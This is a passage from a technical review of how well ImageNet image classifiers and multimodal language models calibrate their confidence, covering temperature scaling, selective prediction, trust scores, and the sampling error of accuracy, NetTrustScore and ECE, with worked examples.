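The multipliers in vector scaling were nearly equal, so the method was almost the same as using one temperature. This suggests that most of the error was uniform overconfidence, which one number can correct. Matrix scaling, a still more general method, must fit about a million numbers for 1,000 classes, and it failed to converge on ImageNet.

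Guo and colleagues looked for the causes of poor calibration on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. Calibration got worse as they made networks deeper or wider, and also when they reduced weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the logarithmic score, a measure of the quality of the network's probabilities, got worse. The researchers did not claim causation, but their results suggested that larger and more accurate networks would be less well calibrated.

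### Newer families and the role of size

Minderer and colleagues at Google checked whether this was still true four years later. They compared families of networks, each a single design in several sizes. Most earlier image classifiers were convolutional networks, which scan a picture for small local patterns. The Vision Transformer (ViT) instead cuts the picture into patches and processes them with an architecture invented for text. MLP-Mixer, also non-convolutional, uses only simple, fully connected layers.

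Both of these families were highly accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017, as was BiT, a family of ResNets with extensive pretraining (a first round of training on another, usually larger, dataset). CLIP, which learns to match pictures with text and was not trained on ImageNet's labels, was well calibrated for its accuracy. SimCLR, which pretrains without labels, and ResNeXt-WSL, which pretrains on social media hashtags, were less well calibrated at a given accuracy. These differences remained after temperature scaling.

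Within most families, larger networks did have a slightly higher calibration error after temperature scaling, but they were also more accurate. The amount of pretraining data made no consistent difference, as two sizes of BiT illustrate:

| Pretraining images | ECE of the smaller BiT (R50x1) | ECE of the larger BiT (R101x3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
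| 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

Neither size nor pretraining explained why some model families were better calibrated than others, so Minderer and colleagues suspected that the difference came from architecture, particularly the absence of convolutions.

The larger comparison by Galil and colleagues suggests that explanation is incomplete. Some ViTs beat every other network on calibration and ranking, but ViTs trained with other recipes were unremarkable. The researchers compared the recipes and found no convincing cause. The only remaining candidate was the number of images processed at each training step, which was 4,096 in the successful recipes and at most 2,048 in the others, but they doubted that so small a difference could matter so much. Knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, consistently improved both calibration and ranking, and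 did so more than any other training method they compared. It helped even when the imitated network was much worse at both.

Galil and colleagues also found almost no correlation between accuracy and calibration error across all 523 networks. Within a single family the correlation was often strong, but its direction varied. Larger and more accurate networks were worse calibrated in the DLA family but better calibrated in the XCiT family. A study of one or two families could therefore have concluded either that larger networks are better calibrated or that they are worse, and the CIFAR-100 experiments of 2017 used only a few designs.

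### Ranking and selective prediction

Calibration matters less to users who can decline doubtful answers. In selective prediction, a classifier answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and leaves the other images to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those images. The table shows how both change for five hypothetical answers as the threshold drops to accept one more at a time.

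| Confidence of the answer added | Right or wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Share of right answers accepted | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 20% | 0% | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.90 | right | 40% | 0% | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.80 | wrong | 60% | 33% | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.60 | right | 80% | 25% | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.40 | wrong | 100% | 40% | 1 | 1 |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The ROC curve plots the last two columns, with the share of wrong answers accepted on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers accepted on the vertical axis. The area under it, the AUROC, is 5/6 here because the three right answers and two wrong ones form six right-wrong pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in five of them.

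The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, also summarises selective prediction in one number, and lower values are better. But it depends heavily on accuracy. Galil and colleagues imagine two classifiers that give every answer the same confidence, one with 80% accuracy and the other with 20%. In both, confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so both have an AUROC of 0.5, but their AURCs are 0.2 and 0.8.

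On ImageNet, the 523 classifiers had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.88, with a median of 0.85. A ViT had the best selective prediction result, with 99% accuracy at 47% coverage. On 45,000 images, it would answer about 21,000 and get about 200 wrong. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a convolutional network, could not reach even 95% accuracy at any coverage. Too many of its mistakes were among its most confident answers, so raising the confidence threshold did not remove them.

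Temperature scaling can change a network's AUROC on ImageNet because, with 1,000 classes, it can change which images get higher confidence than others. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy (2026)* argues that it cannot repair a poor AUROC, since the AUROC ignores any rescaling that keeps confidences in the same order, but this argument holds for two classes and not for 1,000. Galil and colleagues found that ranking improved mostly in networks whose best temperature was below 1. The AUROC tended to get worse in networks that needed a temperature above 1, which is the usual correction for overconfidence. Correcting overconfidence may therefore make a network's confidence slightly less useful for identifying its mistakes.

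Monte Carlo dropout, a measure of confidence that takes more computation, did not help. The network classifies each image many times with different parts randomly switched off, and disagreement between the runs indicates doubt. With 30 runs per image, the AUROC of MobileNet-V2, one of the designs in the Waterloo study, fell from 0.861 to 0.847.

### Trust in a single prediction

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, argued that a classifier may not be the best judge of its own answers. Their "trust score" comes from the training images instead. It compares how far a new image x is from the training examples of the class the classifier chose, h(x), and from those of the nearest other class, h̃(x):

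$$\xi(h,x)=\frac{d\big(x,\hat H_{\tilde h(x)}\big)}{d\big(x,\hat H_{h(x)}\big)}$$

Here d is a distance and Ĥ is the set of training examples of a class, with outliers removed. If an image is at a distance of 1 from the nearest strawberry and 2 from the nearest fig, the answer "strawberry" has a trust score of 2 and "fig" has a score of 0.5. A score below 1 is a warning, because another class is closer than the one the classifier chose.

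Jiang's trust score rates one prediction, while the NetTrustScore rates a whole network. Jiang's score needs no label for the new image, so an operator can use it while a system is running. The score isn't a probability, and a value of 2 doesn't specify how often such answers are right. Calibration therefore doesn't apply to it, though its ranking of predictions can be tested.

Jiang and colleagues found that, on low- and medium-dimensional data, their score identified right and wrong answers better than the classifier's own confidence did. The advantage was smaller on image datasets, and they called the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative. They did not test ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100. Later papers adapted the idea. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together (2022)* combines the similarity of neighbouring training examples with the classifier's own probabilities.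 *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence (2025)* applies a related method to networks trained on ImageNet-1k, estimating confidence from how densely the training images surround a new image.

### From overconfidence to underconfidence

By 2025, it was no longer safe to assume that a good ImageNet classifier was overconfident. Hekler and colleagues compared three newer designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with a ResNet, a ViT and a Swin Transformer. The newer networks were more accurate but had higher calibration errors, because their confidence was too low. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the images and had an expected calibration error of 0.094. If it was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%. *Two Sides of Miscalibration (2023)* had already found that transformers were underconfident on most ImageNet classes.

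This kind of error is easy to correct. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021. More flexible methods did even better, though they had not outperformed temperature scaling in 2017. Hekler and colleagues suggest that network design, pretraining data and modern training techniques may cause the underconfidence, but they did not separate their effects. They also caution that the pattern did not hold for medical images.

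Other recent work supports the view that adjusted confidence is useful on ImageNet. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know (2026)* adjusted the confidence of EVA02-Large, a highly accurate transformer, on one part of the images. On the rest, higher confidence still went with higher accuracy. The paper uses these confidences to build cascades, in which a small model classifies the images it can handle and passes the others to a large one. Researchers also still test new calibration methods on ImageNet. *TrustMix (2026)*, from November, does so with a ViT and with ResNet-152, one of the two designs that Guo and colleagues used nine years earlier.

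### Confidence when a model answers in words

The classifiers described so far have one output for each of the 1,000 classes, but vision-language models such as CLIP have no fixed list of classes. To use CLIP as a classifier, Galil and colleagues converted the image and each class name into vectors (lists of numbers) and measured how similar the image's vector was to each name's. Softmax turned the 1,000 similarities into probabilities, and the largest probability was the confidence. The best-calibrated version of CLIP, which had an extra layer trained on ImageNet, had an ECE of 1.3%, lower than that of 96% of the networks in the study.

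The same procedure is less suitable for SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP. CLIP is trained with a softmax over the candidate texts for each image, so a higher probability for one text means lower probabilities for the others. SigLIP is trained to score each image-text pair separately, so its scores indicate how well a name fits an image but are harder to read as the probability of one class among many. *Language as a Label (2025)* found that a single temperature was less effective for SigLIP than for CLIP-type models, though it tested them on photographs of human postures rather than on ImageNet.

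Multimodal language models, the kind behind current chatbots, write their answers as text. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on 31,250 validation images from 625 classes. In one version of the task, the prompt listed all 1,000 class names and asked for one. The share of answers not on the list ranged from 0.9% for InternVL3.5 to 26.8% for LLaVA-OneVision. The researchers converted each of these answers into a vector and assigned it to the class with the most similar name. With this method, GPT-4o matched the original label on 76.4% of the images, compared with 90.1% for the best conventional classifier. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result is not a guide to the best models of late 2026.

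These results concern accuracy. To test confidence as well, researchers need a number to go with the words, and *Instinct vs. Reflection (2026)* distinguishes three sources for it:

- **Token probabilities.** A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and computes a probability for each. If "golden" has a probability of 0.8 and "retriever" then has 0.95, the answer "golden retriever" has 0.76. Synonyms cause trouble, because a model that is sure of the object may still divide its probability between "laptop" and "notebook computer".
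- **Agreement.** The researcher asks the same question several times. If eight answers out of ten are the same, the confidence is 0.8.
- **Stated confidence.** The model writes down how sure it is, for example "80%".

Token probabilities come closest to an ordinary classifier's confidence if the researcher computes them for every class name and rescales them to add up to 1. Kisel and colleagues note that restricting a model to the class list in this way is about 1,000 times slower than letting it write one answer. Asking the model to state its confidence takes little compute and works even when a company keeps the probabilities secret, but the stated confidence is often unreliable. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much? (2025)* found that a range of vision-language models were persistently miscalibrated, though those that reason with images were notably better. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence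 Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation (2025)* proposes a remedy that alters parts of the picture to simulate different degrees of visual uncertainty.

Any of these numbers can also mislead when applied to a different question from the one the model answered. In one example from Kisel and colleagues, GPT-4o answered "seagull", which is not an ImageNet-1k class, for a picture labelled "breakwater". A model can be rightly confident that it sees a seagull and still be marked as confidently wrong. The number of options also matters. On a subset of 625 images, GPT-4o chose the labelled class 99.6% of the time from four options, three of them random, but only 74.7% of the time from all 1,000. A confidence of 95% could be well calibrated for the four-option task and far too high for the full list.

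### How the measure changes the winner

The large studies of conventional classifiers found that unadjusted softmax confidence is often off by several percentage points, and that scaling with a single temperature removes much of this error on other ImageNet images. A classifier's design and training recipe also affect the error, in ways that can't be predicted from accuracy alone. The studies don't support a general rule that more accurate classifiers are more or less overconfident.

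Nor do they identify one most trustworthy network, because the order depends on the measure. Three pairs from these studies show how easily it reverses:

| Pair | Measures that favour the first network | Measures that favour the second network |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 | accuracy; ECE after temperature scaling | ECE before temperature scaling |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL and ViT-B/32-SAM | accuracy; AURC | ability to exceed 95% accuracy by declining images |
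| BiT-R152x4 and BiT-R50x1 | accuracy; total cost of mistakes and declined images | ECE |

The ConvNeXt comparison reverses after a correction that takes a fraction of a second to compute, so a ranking by unadjusted ECE may show only which developers skipped that step. Minderer and colleagues found that changing the number of bins used to compute ECE could also reverse the relationship between accuracy and calibration error.

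The other two pairs lead to conflicting advice. Minderer and colleagues assigned a penalty to each mistake and to each image the classifier declined. The larger BiT had the lower total penalty whenever the classifiers declined up to 70% of the images, and the same held in the other families they studied, so they recommend the most accurate network available. But they compared networks within a family, and their advice can fail for networks from different families, such as EfficientNet-V2-XL and ViT-B/32-SAM. The ViT is less accurate overall, but it exceeds 95% accuracy whenever it answers fewer than half of the images, while EfficientNet-V2-XL never exceeds 95%. The ViT is therefore the better choice for a user who must keep errors below 5% and can send the remaining images to a person.

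## Sampling error in accuracy and average trust

Wong and colleagues ranked four networks on 2,500 images. A different 2,500 would have given slightly different scores and perhaps a different ranking. They published no error margins, but readers can calculate most of them from the published averages. The calculations here start with the simplest case, which assumes that the 2,500 images were a random sample.

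### The margin on one accuracy

Give each image a score of 1 if the network is right and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy, a, is the average of these scores. Squaring a 1 or a 0 changes nothing, so the average squared score is also a, and the variance of a single score is a − a², or a(1 − a). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the accuracy on a sample and the accuracy on all the images it stands for:

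$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 75.6% on 2,500 images, so the standard error is √(0.756 × 0.244 / 2,500) = 0.0086, or 0.86 percentage points. In large samples, about 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The 95% margin is therefore about 1.7 points, and the confidence interval runs from 73.9% to 77.3%. On all 50,000 validation images, the margin would be about 0.4 points. Using 20 times as many images makes the margin only about 4.5 times smaller because it shrinks with the square root of the number of images.

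*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 95% describes the method, not any single interval. If many researchers each drew 2,500 images and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. The interval for ResNet-50 contains 76.13%, the model's accuracy on the whole validation set.

This textbook formula, the Wald interval, is unreliable for small samples and for accuracies near 100%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards one half. With 30 cases and a success rate of 0.88, the Wald interval runs from 0.763 to 0.996 and the Wilson interval from 0.719 to 0.955. With 2,500 images the choice hardly matters, as it moves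 the ends of the ResNet-50 interval by only 0.04 points.

### Comparing two networks on the same images

MobileNet-V1 was right on 64.5% of the images and ShuffleNet-V2 on 66.1%. Each figure has a margin of about 1.9 points. If the researchers had tested the two networks on separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}$$

This gives a margin of 2.6 points, well above the 1.6-point gap. By that calculation, the sampling of images alone could easily have produced ShuffleNet-V2's lead.

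But both networks classified the same images. If the sample contains many difficult images, both scores fall, and this shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller (2024) therefore recommends a paired comparison in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models. A paired comparison subtracts the scores question by question before averaging.

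For image classifiers the difference on each image is 1 if only ShuffleNet-V2 is right, −1 if only MobileNet-V1 is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Let d be the share of images that exactly one of them gets right, and g the gap in accuracy. The average difference is g and the average squared difference is d, so

$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{d-g^2}{n}}$$

Only the images that exactly one network gets right, a share d of the sample, help show which network is better. A gap of 1.6 points is 40 images out of 2,500. If d is 20%, exactly one network is right on 500 images, with ShuffleNet-V2 right on 270 and MobileNet-V1 on 230. That split would be only slightly surprising from 500 tosses of a fair coin. The margin on the gap is then 1.75 points, slightly more than the gap itself. If d is 15%, the margin is 1.5 points, which is less than the gap. The margin equals the gap when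 d is about 16.7%.

Wong and colleagues do not report d, and nobody can calculate it from the two accuracies. Studies of other networks give an idea of its likely size:

- Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in all 2,145 possible pairs. On average, both networks were right or both were wrong on 85% of images, so d averaged 15%. If the networks had made their mistakes independently, the agreement would have been only 62%.
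- Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, used the same 66 classifiers. They measured how often the less accurate network of a pair was right while the better one was wrong. This share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of them. Since d is the gap plus twice this share, a pair 1.6 points apart would have a d of at most 19.6%.
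- Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied the new mistakes that appear when a developer replaces one classifier with another. Two copies of ResNet-152, trained from different random starting points, had the same accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the validation images. For two copies of ResNet-18, the published error rates imply a d of 12.8%.

The table applies these values to the gap between MobileNet-V1 and ShuffleNet-V2.

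| Source of the value | d | 95% margin on the 1.6-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 trained twice | 10.4% | 1.26 |
| ResNet-18 trained twice | 12.8% | 1.40 |
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 14.2% | 1.48 |
| Average of 2,145 pairs | 15% | 1.52 |
| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-161 | 15.4% | 1.54 |
| Highest value implied by Mania and Sra | 19.6% | 1.73 |
| Independent mistakes | 45% | 2.64 |

The last row reproduces the margin for separate samples, which is far too wide here. The right row for these two networks is probably between 12.8% and 19.6%. They have different designs and are both less accurate than ResNet-18, so they can disagree more often than two copies of ResNet-18. Mania and Sra also found that when two networks are close in accuracy, the weaker one is more often right where the stronger one is wrong. The dividing line of 16.7% falls inside this range, so we can't tell from the published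 figures whether the lead exceeds the usual margin.

A classifier's lead on a sample is still some evidence that it is better. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) checked claims that a new method outperforms older ones. Here too, the papers usually did not report how often two methods were right on the same images, so the researchers estimated this from other data. They then calculated the probability that the claimed winner was not actually better, without favoring either method beforehand. That probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers, which had a median test set of 500 images and a median lead of one percentage point.

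By the same reasoning, the probability that ShuffleNet-V2 is no more accurate than MobileNet-V1 is about 2% if d is 15% and about 4% if d is 20%. Both are below the 5% threshold. The ordinary 95% margin is stricter because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. If the images were drawn at random, ShuffleNet-V2 is probably more accurate, but the difference could be close to zero.

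### Average trust

The NetTrustScore is also an average over the images. Its standard error is the standard deviation of question-answer trust divided by 50, the square root of 2,500. Wong and colleagues don't report the standard deviation, but their table limits it to a range.

The standard deviation is smallest if a network gives all its right answers one confidence and all its wrong answers another. The only variation left is then the difference between the average trust in right answers, C₁, and in wrong ones, 1 − C₀. It is largest if every answer has a trust of exactly 0 or 1, the two ends of the scale. With T for the NetTrustScore,

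$$\sqrt{a(1-a)}\,\lvert C_1+C_0-1\rvert\;\le\; SD\;\le\;\sqrt{T(1-T)}$$

For MobileNet-V1, the limits are 0.169 and 0.452, so the standard error is between 0.0034 and 0.0090. Across all four networks, the standard error ranges from about 0.003 to 0.009.

MobileNet-V1 and ShuffleNet-V2 are 0.010 apart in NetTrustScore. If the samples were separate, the margin on this gap would be between 0.009 and 0.025. The gap exceeds it only near the lower limit, which would require almost no variation in confidence among right answers or among wrong ones. Pairing narrows the margin by an amount that depends on how strongly the two networks' trust scores are correlated across images. Miller gives the relation:

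$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A,s_B)}$$

If each network's trust score has a standard error of 0.0055, near the middle of the range, the gap of 0.010 exceeds the margin only if the correlation between their trust scores is above 0.57. The correlation between the two networks' right and wrong answers would be 0.67 if d were 15% and 0.56 if d were 20%. If their trust scores are correlated about as strongly, this comparison is as close as the one for accuracy. Wong and colleagues call ShuffleNet-V2's score "noticeably higher" than MobileNet-V1's and use the comparison to argue for designs that balance size, accuracy and trustworthiness, but the figures are too uncertain to give that argument much support.

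ResNet-50's lead of 0.063 over MobileNet-V1 is much less likely to be due to sampling error. With the largest possible standard errors and separate samples, the margin of error is 0.024. It would be 0.034 even if the two networks' trust scores moved in exactly opposite directions from image to image. The table gives the results for this pair and for each pair of neighbours in the ranking. The paired margins for accuracy use the highest d consistent with Mania and Sra's 9% limit.

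| Pair | Gap in accuracy (points) | Margin, separate samples | Margin, paired | Gap in NetTrustScore | Margin, separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 and ShuffleNet-V2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | up to 1.7 | 0.010 | 0.009 to 0.025 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 and MobileNet-V2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | up to 1.8 | 0.016 | 0.009 to 0.025 |
| MobileNet-V2 and ResNet-50 | 6.9 | 2.5 | up to 1.9 | 0.037 | 0.010 to 0.024 |
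| MobileNet-V1 and ResNet-50 | 11.1 | 2.5 | up to 2.1 | 0.063 | 0.010 to 0.024 |

Pairing clearly matters in the second row, where the accuracy gap is well above the paired margin but no larger than the margin for separate samples. ResNet-50's first place is secure on both measures. The order of the three small networks by NetTrustScore is less certain, although MobileNet-V2's lead of 0.026 over MobileNet-V1 just exceeds the largest possible margin for separate samples.

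### Average overconfidence

All four networks reported more confidence on average than their accuracy justified, by 4.8 to 7.9 points. The draw of images is a poor explanation for this. For a single image, overconfidence is the confidence minus 1 if the answer is right, and the confidence itself if it is wrong. Its size, ignoring the sign, is always one minus the question-answer trust, so the published NetTrustScore also limits its variance:

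$$\mathrm{Var}\le (1-T)-(\text{average overconfidence})^2$$

The largest possible margins are 1.8 points for ResNet-50 and 2.1 for MobileNet-V1, with the other two in between. MobileNet-V2 is the least overconfident, at 4.8 points, and even that is more than twice its largest possible margin of 2.0. A sample of 2,500 is therefore large enough to detect overconfidence of this size, but not to reliably order networks that are close together.

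The sample can't be used to rank the models by overconfidence either. ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2 differ by only 0.4 points on this measure. With separate samples, the margin of error on that difference is at least 1.6 points, and pairing the results by image would have to remove nearly all of the variation to bring it below 0.4.

### How the researchers may have chosen the images

All these margins assume that each image was selected independently and with the same probability. Wong and colleagues don't explain how they selected the images. They could have drawn them at random from the whole validation set, taken two or three from each of the 1,000 classes, or taken all 50 from each of 50 classes.

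With a random draw from the validation set the formulas apply almost unchanged. About 77 of the 1,000 classes would have no image in the sample, but this is part of the sampling error already counted. If the aim is to estimate a network's result on the validation set itself, the margin is slightly too wide, because the sample already includes 5% of those images. The finite-population correction multiplies the standard error by

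$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

where N is the number of images in the full set. For 2,500 out of 50,000 the factor is 0.975, which reduces ResNet-50's margin from 1.68 points to 1.64. When n equals N the factor is zero, since a network's accuracy on the whole validation set is then known exactly.

The correction doesn't apply to claims about new images. Miller treats the questions in a test as a draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population", and on that view even a score on all 50,000 images has a margin of error of 0.4 points. Anglin advises researchers to decide first whether their labelled data are all the data the classifier will be used on or only a sample.

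Sampling two or three images from every class would give slightly smaller margins than a random draw. Every class would be represented almost equally, so the sample could not contain too many images from easy or difficult classes by chance.

The published results fit neither of these methods well. For images labelled "monitor", Hryniowski and colleagues found many wrong answers with low trust, spread along one row of the trust matrix, but two or three images could fill at most three cells of that row. The smooth curves of trust density also fit poorly with so few images. For two or three images, their formula gives each bell curve a width of about 0.32, a third of the whole scale, which would blur most of the separate peaks they describe.

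Fifty complete classes would explain both results. The researchers also seem to have chosen the classes by theme. Those named in the two papers include a teapot, a hammer, a table lamp, a cellphone, a laptop, a rocking chair and an acoustic guitar, and nearly all are household objects. None is an animal, although animals make up about four in ten of the classes in ImageNet-1k. These are still inferences, because the researchers may have discussed only the classes that interested them, and 25 classes with 100 training images each would also give 2,500.

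### When images come in classes

If the sample does consist of 50 complete classes, the margins calculated so far are too small for any claim about all 1,000, because some classes are much easier than others. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that the best contest result for each class ranged from 59.0% accuracy on the hardest class to 100% on 121 classes. Water bottles, a class in the Waterloo study, were among the difficult ones. Once a few images have shown that a class is difficult, the remaining images of that class add less information than the same number from new classes.

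Statisticians call such groups clusters. They measure the similarity within them by the intra-class correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. With B images in each cluster, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect}=1+\rho(B-1),\qquad n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{\text{design effect}}$$

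The effective sample size is the number of independently drawn images that would give the same precision. Wong and colleagues do not report accuracy by class, so the table shows what ResNet-50's margin would be under three possible amounts of variation between classes.

| Standard deviation of class accuracies | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin on 75.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
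| 5 points | 0.014 | 1.7 | 1,500 | 2.2 points |
| 10 points | 0.054 | 3.7 | 680 | 3.2 points |
| 15 points | 0.122 | 7.0 | 360 | 4.4 points |

A design effect of this size is not unusual. Miller analysed DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages, a design effect of about 9. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding from the same year that typical evaluations of language models understate standard errors by 40 to 60%.

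Comparisons between two networks have less sampling error, because a class that is difficult for both lowers both scores. The error depends on how much the gap between the networks varies from class to class. With 50 classes of equal size, the standard error of the overall gap is the standard deviation of the 50 class gaps divided by √50.

ShuffleNet-V2's 1.6-point lead over MobileNet-V1 exceeds its margin only if this standard deviation is below 5.8 points. With 50 images per class and a d of 15%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. If ShuffleNet-V2's true advantage also varied by about 2 points from class to class, the total would exceed 5.8. Since the two networks have different designs, the advantage probably varies more than that, so if the sample is 50 complete classes, their order is unresolved.

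The larger differences would probably remain with a different choice of classes. The 6.9-point lead would fall within its margin of error only if the gap between ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2 had a standard deviation of at least about 25 points across classes. The choice of classes could explain MobileNet-V2's 4.8 points of overconfidence only if its average overconfidence varied by more than 17 points from class to class.

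These calculations still treat the 50 classes as a random draw from the 1,000. If the researchers chose household objects on purpose, the margins apply at most to other household objects. A network that does well on teapots and hammers may do better or worse on breeds of dog, and a standard error calculated from the 2,500 images cannot account for that difference.

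## Calibration error and single-class results from small samples

Accuracy and the NetTrustScore are averages over all the images, so lucky and unlucky draws partly cancel. The expected calibration error (ECE) adds up the sizes of many gaps between confidence and accuracy and ignores their direction, so random errors in those gaps don't cancel. Results for single classes are each based on few images. A sample of 2,500 images is often too small to estimate either ECE or single-class results well.

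### Computing the ECE

Suppose a test produces n answers, sorted by confidence into B bins. If bin b holds n_b answers, with mean confidence conf(b) and accuracy acc(b), then

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The table works through an imaginary test with 100 answers. A fifth bin, from 0 to 0.2, is empty.

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
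|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 10 | 0.32 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.71 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.012 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 60 | 0.94 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.054 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.084. The network's mean confidence is 0.788 and its accuracy is 0.72, so it is overconfident by 0.068 on average. The ECE is higher because it adds the underconfidence in the lowest bin rather than subtracting it.

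*Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2020) proves that the true calibration error is at least as large as this average difference. For ResNet-50 in the Waterloo study, the difference was 5.2 points. Calculating this lower limit requires no bins, which avoids most of the problems described below.

The bins in the table have equal width, which is the usual choice. But networks give most of their answers with high confidence, so the top bin fills up while others stay nearly empty. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, observe that one or two bins typically determine most of the result. The alternative is equal-mass bins, with boundaries set so that each holds the same number of answers. Five equal-mass bins would hold 20 answers each, merging the two lowest bins in the table and splitting the top one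 into three.

### Why a calibrated network appears miscalibrated

If a perfectly calibrated network gives 167 answers with a confidence of 0.86, about 143 or 144 of them will be right on average. One sample might have 139 right and another 148, and in both cases the gap between accuracy and confidence is between 2 and 3 points. Over many samples the accuracy averages 0.86, but the size of the gap is never negative, so its average is above zero. The measured calibration error is therefore too high on average, since the true error is zero. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, point out that the size of this overestimate may differ between models, which can distort comparisons.

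The size of the bias is easy to approximate. Let s be the standard deviation of a single answer within a bin, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong. With equal-mass bins, each holds n/B answers, so chance moves a bin's accuracy by a standard deviation of s√(B/n). The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. A perfectly calibrated network therefore has an apparent ECE of about

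$$s\sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi n}}$$

With 15 bins and a typical s of 0.35, which corresponds to a bin where 86% of answers are right, this is 2.2% on 2,500 images and 0.5% on 50,000. A network that gives more of its answers with near certainty has a lower s. With an s of 0.25, the figures would be 1.5% and 0.3%.

More images do not help if the number of bins grows as fast. The formula gives 0.7% for the 25,000 images and 15 bins that Guo and colleagues used, but 1.4% for the 40,000 images and 100 bins that Minderer and colleagues used.

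The bias shrinks when the true calibration error is large, because sampling noise then rarely changes the sign of a bin's gap. The next table assumes 15 equal-mass bins, s = 0.35, and the same true gap in every bin.

| True calibration error | Average ECE on 2,500 images | Average ECE on 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

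On 2,500 images, the ECE of a perfectly calibrated network also varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. A sample of this size could not reliably distinguish such a network from one with a true error of 1%. It is enough to reveal overconfidence of 5 to 8 points, as in the Waterloo study, but would be of little use for comparing the four networks after temperature scaling, which typically leaves an error of around 2%.

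### What wide bins hide

Binning can also make the ECE too low. In the first table, the answers with confidence between 0.2 and 0.4 were underconfident by 8 points, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 were overconfident by 10. Merging the two bins gives 20 answers with a mean confidence of 0.41 and an accuracy of 0.40, a gap of 1 point. Their contribution to the ECE drops from 0.018 to 0.002, although the network's answers have not changed.

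Nixon and colleagues warn that, because of this cancellation, a new method may lower ECE without improving calibration. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, grouping answers into bins can lower the calibration error but never raise it. For any set of bins, they also construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. The network in this case always reports a confidence near 0.5, but within each bin its answers are always right up to a certain confidence and always wrong above it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a similar example with two bins, where the binned error is close to zero and the true error is 0.5.

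Real networks are less extreme, but Kumar and colleagues found signs of the same problem on ImageNet. They took VGG16, an older network with an accuracy of 64.3%, and split the validation set into three parts:

- 20,000 images to recalibrate the network with Platt scaling, a relative of temperature scaling
- 5,000 images to set the boundaries of equal-mass bins
- 25,000 images to measure the calibration error

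They measured the root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins. It rose with more bins, and they concluded that the true error was at least twice as high. The ordinary ECE also rose with more bins, whether the bins had equal mass or equal width.

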